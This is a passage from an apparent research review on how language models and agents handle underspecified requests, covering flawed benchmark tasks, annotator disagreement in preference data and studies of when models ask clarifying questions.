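The rule makes the benchmark look worse than a typical developer would have judged it. If each of the three developers had independently flagged only 15% of descriptions, the rule would still have flagged about 39%. OpenAI accepted that it was discarding some good tasks to be more confident in the rest. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on these 500. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to selecting easier tasks.

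The screening still missed many flawed tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Three developers had approved each of these tasks in the 2024 screening. Like the workers who missed readings in AmbigQA, they probably found it hard to notice an omission before seeing a competent attempt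 fail because of it.

OpenAI also found that a model can pass an unclear task by remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from Django's release notes. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of how the model would handle a gap in a new project, where it has nothing to recall.

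OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automatic filter flagged suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). The agents could run tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish gaps a model could fill by exploring the project from requirements nobody could have inferred.

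In this second audit, OpenAI renamed "wide tests" as "underspecified prompts". The tests in these tasks check a requirement that the description omits. Maintainers can add the requirement to the description or drop it from the tests. Either repair makes the score a better measure of programming, but it also removes a case where a model should notice that something is missing. A thoroughly repaired benchmark therefore can't show whether models notice missing requirements.

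### Why annotators disagree

Most preference data consists only of labellers' choices, with no tests to check them against. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels for each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each labelled by three to five. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

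The researchers listed causes of disagreement using 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each, and their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa) in both. They attributed 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2 to underspecified tasks, where the two responses followed different valid readings. For example, when asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Length was a more common cause (38% and 44%), and a pair could have more than one cause.

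These figures imply that annotators disagreed about what the task meant in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Unclear requests are probably more common, because annotators have no differing interpretations to disagree about when both responses make the same unstated assumption.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from differing tastes rather than mistakes, but they inferred this from the requests and responses without interviewing the annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues warn that people often give an answer without holding any real preference, or make one up on the spot. Using two preference-training datasets, they showed that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. That result concerns harm, not unclear tasks, but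 a labeller with no stake in a vague request could easily invent a preference between two readings of it. The question is hard to settle because very few public datasets keep more than one label per item. For the same reason, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used the same two datasets as Zhang and colleagues.

Developers commonly reduce such labels to the majority's choice and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score that then guides the chat model's training. In the usual form, named after Bradley and Terry, the scores *r* of two responses A and B determine the probability that a person prefers A:

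P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If half the users mean the reading that response A follows and half mean the one that response B follows, a reward model should give the two responses about the same score. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models instead favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. They also tried to use the gap between the scores to identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on. Standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

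Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help, because a reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent disagreement between annotators. Reward models that predicted a range of scores did better, reaching at most 0.65. So a dataset that records several readings improves training only if the model trained on it can represent them.

### Do the labels teach models not to ask?

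The theory that training on the next response favours guessing predicts that labels will penalise clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in language models used as judges. On underspecified requests from an existing test, the judge gave replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, and replies that covered several readings 8.48. In WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, they found six underspecified cases in which one model had asked a question, and that model lost five of them. Six cases are very few, and in the larger comparison the replies may also have differed in length and detail.

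*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in conversations between people, 100 each from emotional support, language lessons and requests for charitable donations. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, a model wrote its own version from the same conversation so far. GPT-4 then identified clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see", after two of the researchers had labelled a sample, agreeing with a kappa of 0.72. Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. In emotional support, the figures were 3.1% and zero.

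Automatic labels for such rare events are noisy. In a similar check for *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a smaller model scored 0.67 out of 1 at recognising clarifications, and the sample contained only seven.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then on preference data. They saved ten versions during each stage and tested them on the emotional-support conversations. Training on example conversations had no measurable effect. As preference training went on, the model asked clarifying questions less and less at the points where human supporters had asked them (agreement had a correlation of −0.78 with the amount of training). It did not ask fewer clarifying questions overall, since the rate was 0.5% of turns before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

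The researchers also compared Llama 7B models that others had trained on human preferences. Preference training reduced the rate of clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method. These averages don't isolate clarifying questions, which were much less common than the other two.

These comparisons are evidence that preference training as a whole causes a change, and for clarifying questions they establish a change in timing more than in number. They don't show which feature of the preference data is responsible. On that, Shaikh and colleagues offer only a correlation. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. The count includes any question, even a closing offer of more help, and the rejected responses may have been worse in other ways.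 The dataset is also synthetic, so its labels record a model's preferences rather than those of human labellers.

When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, the share of its turns containing follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. But its agreement with people about when to ask for clarification got slightly worse.

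Other researchers have also proposed the labels as the cause. Su and Cardie (2026) used AmbigQA to test whether models ask, and they argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that training rewards direct answers, but they did not vary the training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) "speculate" about the same cause in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, but they also ran a relevant experiment. They trained models on two kinds of preference label, one based on the clarifying question alone and the other on the answer that followed a simulated user's reply. The second kind improved the match between the models' answers and what the different users wanted by 4 to 5 points of F1.

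That comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels, and it shows that changing how developers judge questions can make a model's questions more useful. It tested small models on short factual questions, with users who always cooperated. It does not show how much of a commercial model's reluctance to ask comes from its labels, since companies also train on example responses and automatic scores.

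## Controlled tests of questions and chat requests

A model that answers an unclear question without asking for clarification may have missed the ambiguity, or may have detected it and answered anyway. In the first case it has to learn to detect unclear questions, and in the second it only has to act on what it detects. Su and Cardie tried to distinguish the two cases and concluded that models often detect ambiguity but don't show it. They have much stronger evidence that models don't ask than that models detect the ambiguity.

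### Noticing and asking

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, whose annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models answered every question and, in a separate setting, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model then marked whether each response from the answering setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. Yet none asked for clarification in more than 5% of its replies to those questions, and seven asked in fewer than 1%. The table shows results for six of the models without reference material.

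| Model | Flagged as ambiguous: ambiguous / clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous / clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 51.8% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 61.9% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 30.4% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% / 61.6% | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 68.2% | 1.9% / 2.8% |

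The models also flagged many clear questions as unclear, which weakens the claim that they can detect unclear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear and unclear questions about equally often, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. With the two groups weighted equally, all ten models had an accuracy between 51% and 62%, where guessing would score 50%.

Some of the "clear" questions may really be ambiguous, because AmbigQA's annotators often missed readings. But the dataset also contains 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each worded to fit a single answer, and GPT-4.1 labeled 52% of those ambiguous as well. The prompt may have encouraged this by counting a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of many questions.

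The models also identified two things with the same name more often than people did, and identified questions with an unclear scope less often. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

Giving the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question made them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. The passages still made nine of the ten models slightly better at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones, in most cases because the models flagged fewer clear ones.

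The exact ask rates deserve little weight, because the researchers had told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions, and because the automatic labels are inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the labels show an answer in 99.5% of replies, a question in 0.3% and no refusals, so about 99% of replies should count as plain answers, but the reported figure is 91.7%. An error of that size doesn't change the finding that models mostly answer, but it is larger than any difference between their ask rates.

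The models were also old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The newest ones in its main results were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, though one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models.

### Why a low ask rate proves little

Newer models still tend to answer before asking what the user means. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Each model talked with a simulated user who had one reading of the question in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and otherwise told the model to use its best judgement. The researchers ran each question once for every reading, which made 3,649 conversations.

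GPT-5.4 completed 32% of its conversations without a wrong assumption or a repeated or irrelevant question, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31%. Under this design, a model that always answers one reading per question will match the user in only 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31%, however sensibly it chooses. The low scores therefore show that the models commit to one reading, but not that they choose a bad one.

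Suppose nine in ten people who ask when the first Harry Potter film came out mean the general release. A model that gives that date will satisfy most of them, but the test gives the London premiere equal weight. Under the value-of-information rule, a model should answer directly when one reading is likely enough and a mistake would do little harm. A model that rarely asks for clarification could therefore be showing good or bad judgement, depending on how often people mean each reading, which AmbigQA doesn't record.

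The ask rate also groups together replies that are very different for the user. Under Su and Cardie's labels, a reply counts as an answer without a question whether it gives both release dates, states its assumption, or makes an assumption without saying so.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by filtering the questions. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone who asks means the footballer, so a clarifying question would be unnatural. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several well-known scientists had that name. They also required the ambiguity to be visible in the question itself, since the model would not see the documents that revealed the other readings.

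On the factual questions that remained, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 1.2 clarifying questions per conversation, whereas it asked in only 0.3% of its replies to Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. The two tests used different questions, and Ta and colleagues' set-up allowed up to five rounds of clarification, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more. But how often a model asks can vary widely between tests, so it is risky to treat the ask rate as a fixed trait.

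Ta and colleagues score the whole conversation rather than the ask rate. A model gets 1 point for identifying the intended reading and loses points for the amount of text it produces and for unhelpful questions. *Regret* is the difference between this score and that of a reference strategy with the same possible readings and penalties. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 identified the intended reading about equally often (80% and 79%), but Scout asked 2.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.44, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1.

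These scores depend on the penalties the researchers chose. One model, K2 Think V2, scored −4.24 mainly because it produced so much text, though it also asked about four questions per conversation. The results also depend on how the simulated user replies. When the replies were vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked about twice as many questions and identified the intended reading slightly less often (67% instead of 71%). Like Dutta and colleagues, Ta and colleagues treat the remaining readings as equally likely.

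Asking more questions does not by itself solve the problem. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to clarify every ambiguity before answering, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and the share that ended with a correct answer fell from 63% to 60%. Repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. Sometimes the model asked for finer distinctions on a point the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had already understood correctly.

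In this test, answering first and accepting a correction took fewer turns than asking. That advantage depends on the user noticing every wrong assumption. A real user who asks for a release date doesn't already know it, so they may accept the premiere date without realising that it answers a different question. The researchers prompted the models to state their assumptions, which would help a real user notice the wrong ones.

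As Zhang and Choi point out, a clarifying question helps only if the model can answer the clarified version. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 without reference passages correctly answered only 55% of questions rewritten to have a single reading.

### Inferring the task and finding the missing fact

A model that can infer what the user wants has less need to ask. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied this ability in people and models who could not ask questions. They had to label sentences X or Y, and either of two features could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. They saw one labelled example of each class, but these examples fitted both rules, so only the instruction could show which rule applied.

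When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close. Large models without that training and smaller models with it did much worse. In a second experiment, the instruction didn't make clear which feature mattered, and participants saw up to twenty labelled examples, one after another. The best model did better than the people, but every model fell well short of an ideal statistical learner.

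Human feedback therefore seems to help large models infer an unclear task, even though Shaikh and colleagues found that preference training made a model worse at timing its clarifying questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because OpenAI had also trained these models on highly rated model outputs. The tasks were also very simple. The evidence from ordinary questions is less favourable. According to Su and Cardie, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models often do worse when a question has several interpretations.

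A model can't infer a missing fact that could be anything. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't tell how many are left without knowing how many she started with. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) consists of problems like this, each solvable once the model learns one more fact. The model picks a question from a list, so the researchers can mark its choice right or wrong.

OpenAI's o1-preview picked the correct option from a list in 91% of school mathematics word problems, but in only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems about stacking blocks. No other model exceeded 50% on either of the last two. The lists averaged 38 options in logic and 46 in planning, against 3.5 in mathematics, so some of the difference comes from their length.

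Models that could solve a complete problem could not always identify what was missing from an incomplete one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of all 1,150 logic puzzles, but chose the right question for only 37% of them. This is a lenient measure of solving ability, because each puzzle's answer is either true or false and the model had to solve only one of several versions. In planning, the ability to solve the problem mattered more. When the researchers kept only the problems that GPT-4o could solve in complete form, its success at choosing the question rose from 16% to 36% with step-by-step reasoning.

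The researchers also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let models reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact. Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, however, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking replied "not sure" only 0.7% to 4.6% of the time. Across models and problems, success at detecting a gap correlated only weakly with success at identifying what was missing (0.09 to 0.29, depending on problem type). Training a model to notice gaps may therefore not teach it which question to ask.

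Li and colleagues finished their experiments in March 2025. Models have since become much better at logic and planning, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

### When the details arrive one at a time

People often supply missing details later in a conversation, whether or not the model asks for them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal no more than one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably assume, without saying so, that nothing melts, and answer three hours instead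 of the correct five.

The researchers tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition. On average, models performed 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on mathematics dropped from 92% to 71%. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, and models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording itself accounted for little of the drop.

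Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models that propose a full solution too early, assume the missing details, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. An additional experiment supports that explanation. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o scored 77%, compared with 91% when it received the same list at the start. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

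The simulated user makes the test easier than real use in one respect, because it always supplies all the information by the end. Real users may not, so the researchers expect larger losses in real use. The test is harder in another respect, because a real user who saw "three hours" might object that the snowballs are melting, whereas the simulated user moves on to the next detail. Splitting an instruction into as many pieces as possible is also artificial, although two pieces were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less reliable.

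Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward and again found a loss, averaging 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. But some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the method to 750 questions that each require several facts. Across ten models working from memory, the average score fell from 23 to 19 out of 100, a loss of 17%. More than half of that loss appeared even when the model received all the pieces in a single message, so for these questions, unlike in the original experiment, the rewording did more harm than spreading the pieces over several turns. When the models could also retrieve documents, using everything the user had said so far as the search query, the average loss was 11.7%.

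With retrieval, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points when the details came gradually, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 45% to 72% after training. The training included examples of waiting for the details before answering.

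## Controlled tests of agents given incomplete tasks

An agent can build a long series of actions on one wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends thirty steps on a report by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure what such gaps cost, researchers start from a fully specified task, remove or blur some of the information, and keep the files, tools and scoring the same. The fullest version of this design compares three success rates: *F* with the full instruction, *H* with part of it hidden, and *A* with the same part hidden but someone available to answer questions. The gap costs *F* − *H*, and the share of that loss which asking recovers is:

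(*A* − *H*) / (*F* − *H*)

This compares the two approaches on the same task. *F* is what improving the dataset could achieve if somebody wrote the missing details into the instruction, and *A* is what the agent achieves by asking for them. The comparison leaves out the work of finding those details, which the researchers already had but an annotator may not. It also doesn't show how often people omit such details.

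*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used all three conditions on the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had screened for vague descriptions. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing many of the code snippets and error messages. In the asking condition, GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and the locations of the files that needed changing. Agents had to ask questions in this condition because they otherwise seldom did.

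Every model did better with answers than without them, and better still with the full report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 39.6% of the shortened tasks when it could ask questions, about 80% of its score on the full reports. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 41.8%, only 61% of its score on the full reports. The newer model was much better at using a complete report but hardly better when it had to ask for the missing parts.

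Even the full reports have the gaps that OpenAI's later audit found, and a simulated user who knows only the report can't fill them.

### How researchers make a task incomplete

Pu and colleagues automated the removal of information and produced 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. A language model reads a complete instruction and marks each piece of information that could come out. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and again for how easily an agent could recover the right one. These ratings give a priority for removal:

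priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output filename that the scoring program checks for gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then deletes the chosen piece or replaces it with a vague phrase. Because the ratings are only predictions, the researchers use trial runs to sort the shortened tasks into the four classes, from outcome-critical to new task.

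Deleting a detail from an instruction can leave an obviously broken sentence. One instruction told the agent to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue and to centre every value horizontally. After deletion, the second requirement read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A user who forgets a detail usually writes a normal sentence, so agents may notice these artificial gaps more easily than real ones. In a trial on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks after deletion but 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced the missing detail. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while a deletion may prompt them to ask.

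*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For all three, agents succeeded less often when the information was missing than when it was ambiguous. The two results are compatible because an ambiguous version here keeps part of the information, such as a set of possible outcomes, while "the file" gives an agent almost none.

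### How much asking recovers

The clearest measurements by Pu and colleagues come from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents choose and use software tools. The researchers kept only tasks that three reference models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had each solved in at least one of three runs. Opus 4.5's baseline is therefore 100%. It succeeded on 60.5% of tasks with one piece of information removed and 38.7% with two removed. When it could ask a simulated user questions, its success rate rose by 13.2 percentage points in the first case and 41.9 in the second. These percentages imply 38 tasks with one piece removed and 62 with two, so the 13.2-point gain represents five tasks.

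The table combines both groups. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, which is an easier standard than in real use, where a person usually runs a task once. The last column shows the gain in points divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Full instruction | Incomplete, no asking | Incomplete, asking allowed | Ask rate | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
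| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Asking recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss, depending on the model. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers selected tasks that the models had already solved. If the models ran those tasks again with the full instructions, they would probably solve fewer than 100% of them, so there would be less loss to recover.

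As expected from theory, 28 of the 31 extra tasks that Opus 4.5 solved by asking were in the outcome-critical class, where every trial run had failed. On the 20 benign tasks, where agents could infer what was missing, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse when it could ask (85% instead of 95%, a difference of two tasks).

Results on the other two benchmarks were less encouraging. On office tasks from TheAgentCompany, asking added only 4 to 7 points, depending on the model, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs. These tasks are long, and agents often fail them for other reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro's coding tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of coding runs, compared with 73% on MCP-Atlas, and gained nothing.

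All of these ask rates come from agents that had a strong hint. Their instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and that a grader would look for exact answers, and told them to ask the user for missing details. The rates are also imprecise, since the paper's separate count of MCP-Atlas runs in which the agent asked questions implies rates 4 to 17 points lower.

The models in that test are about a year old. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a more recent test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, found no clear improvement when GPT-6 Astra was forced to ask at least one question. On 38 information-gathering cases, its completion score rose from 0.762 to 0.776, while the average number of steps rose from 41 to 49. On 152 similar cases adapted to particular users, the score fell from 0.582 to 0.549, which could be due to chance, and the average number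 of steps rose from 37 to 50. Compulsory questions may mostly add work when nobody has deliberately removed a critical detail from the task.

### Which facts agents ask about

Points gained per question is a poor measure of judgement by itself, because a model can get a good ratio by asking rarely and failing most tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure of any model, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. The measure is more useful for comparing models that gained the same amount. On MCP-Atlas, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions in 300 runs and Sonnet 4.5 about 185.

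Researchers disagree about whether the wording of agents' questions is the problem. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on mobile phones, reports that agents phrase their questions well when they ask and that the bottleneck is whether they ask at all. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in questions, and it flagged poor quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions. The most common fault was combining several questions in one message, though this criticism is debatable because OpenAI recommends a single message over half a dozen separate ones. The language model also flagged a more serious fault, asking about the wrong thing, in 41% of all runs with questions and 58% of those that failed.

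Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, designed a test, Ask2Decide, in which they could calculate what each missing fact was worth. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator", played by a person or a model, knows about changes that the records lack. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The value of a fact is then:

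Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

The agent chooses the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and Δ is the loss it still risks. Δ is similar to the value of information from the theory section, but is based on the worst case instead of the average. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, Δ is zero and asking about the fact can't help.

In a task about door-to-door rides, the records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today's deadline is 10:00. For an agent that has only the records, this fact has a Δ of 0.353. Vehicle 2 must also return early, by 10:40, but the best plan already meets that deadline, so the fact's Δ is zero. Tang and colleagues call a fact like this, which resembles an important one but doesn't affect the plan, a *twin*. An agent that asks about everything will learn important facts and twins equally often, while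 an agent that reasons about its plan should learn more of the important ones.

The four models tested were only slightly selective. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the twins. On the 17 large tasks in which the solver could prove the best plan, it averaged about eleven questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Missing facts made its plans worse. The average loss of its first plan was 0.03 when every fact was supplied and 0.60 when it had to ask, and in the latter case 58% of its plans were impossible to carry out.

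The operator in the test answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. This rule stops an agent from collecting every hidden fact at once, but it also makes asking harder than it would be in an office, where a real dispatcher would probably answer the open question with the return time of vehicle 1. The low scores therefore partly measure how well an agent can guess what to ask about when it can't use the most natural question.

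An agent can also get a good final result without asking about what is unclear. The agent could revise a plan twice after the operator rejected it. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, yet rejections reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Sometimes the agent succeeds by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successes by agents that operated websites using images from the user's point of view. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item when the request still had at least two readings that called for different choices.

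### When an answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made and supplied the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps an agent normally needs. The agents could not ask, so their own judgement about when to interrupt didn't affect the result. The researchers expected the value of an answer about missing information *d*, arriving at time *t*, to obey this limit:

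value(*d*, *t*) ≤ value(*d*, 0) × (1 − *C*(*d*, *t*))

*C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. A goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so *C* should rise quickly when the goal is missing. The location of an input file affects only the steps that use the file.

The results on MCP-Atlas roughly fit this pattern. A task again counted as solved if any of its three runs succeeded. When the goal was missing and agents got no answer, the success rate was 0.40. An answer at 10% raised it to 0.78, close to the 0.80 with the full instruction. At 30% the rate was 0.50, and by 70% the answer no longer helped. For missing inputs, the rate was 0.33 without an answer, 0.46 with one at 10%, and 0.36 at both 30% and 50%. At 90% it was 0.25, worse than with no answer. However, some of these groups had as few as five cases, so differences of this size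 could be chance.

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents with a missing constraint had a success rate of 0.68 when they learned it 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when they never learned it. The abstract's claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none is therefore too strong.

These results suggest that an agent should check an unclear goal before it starts but can look for a missing input before asking for it. That fits what Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw in coding, where the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

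When agents decided for themselves whether to ask for clarification, those that asked did so late. In 300 sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues had found that these models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of cases. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and the strong hint that Pu and colleagues gave may explain part of the difference.

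The wording of the prompt affects how often some agents ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full or a shortened report and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. Under neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, it failed to ask on 18% and asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. The same encouragement made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions on 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. However, the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that sensibly explored the code for longer before asking would be counted as failing to ask.

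### Missing goals and unstated rules

An agent can also finish a task but break a rule while doing it. Huang and colleagues therefore scored completion and compliance separately in AM-Bench. *Completion* means the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and *compliance* means it respected the task's restrictions. Success requires both. They tested five models in four harnesses, three times on each version of each task, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, which were used to calculate both the ask rate and the last column, an estimate of success if somebody had answered.

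| What the instruction lacked | Completion | Compliance | Success | Ask rate | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
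| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents mostly left the work undone without doing harm. In one such task, the request identified an input file and listed some restrictions but left out the instruction to count the file's lines. No agent could be expected to guess that, so stopping was reasonable, though it counted as a failure. In a closer look at one model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended incomplete but compliant, but the agent had asked for information in only 55 of them.

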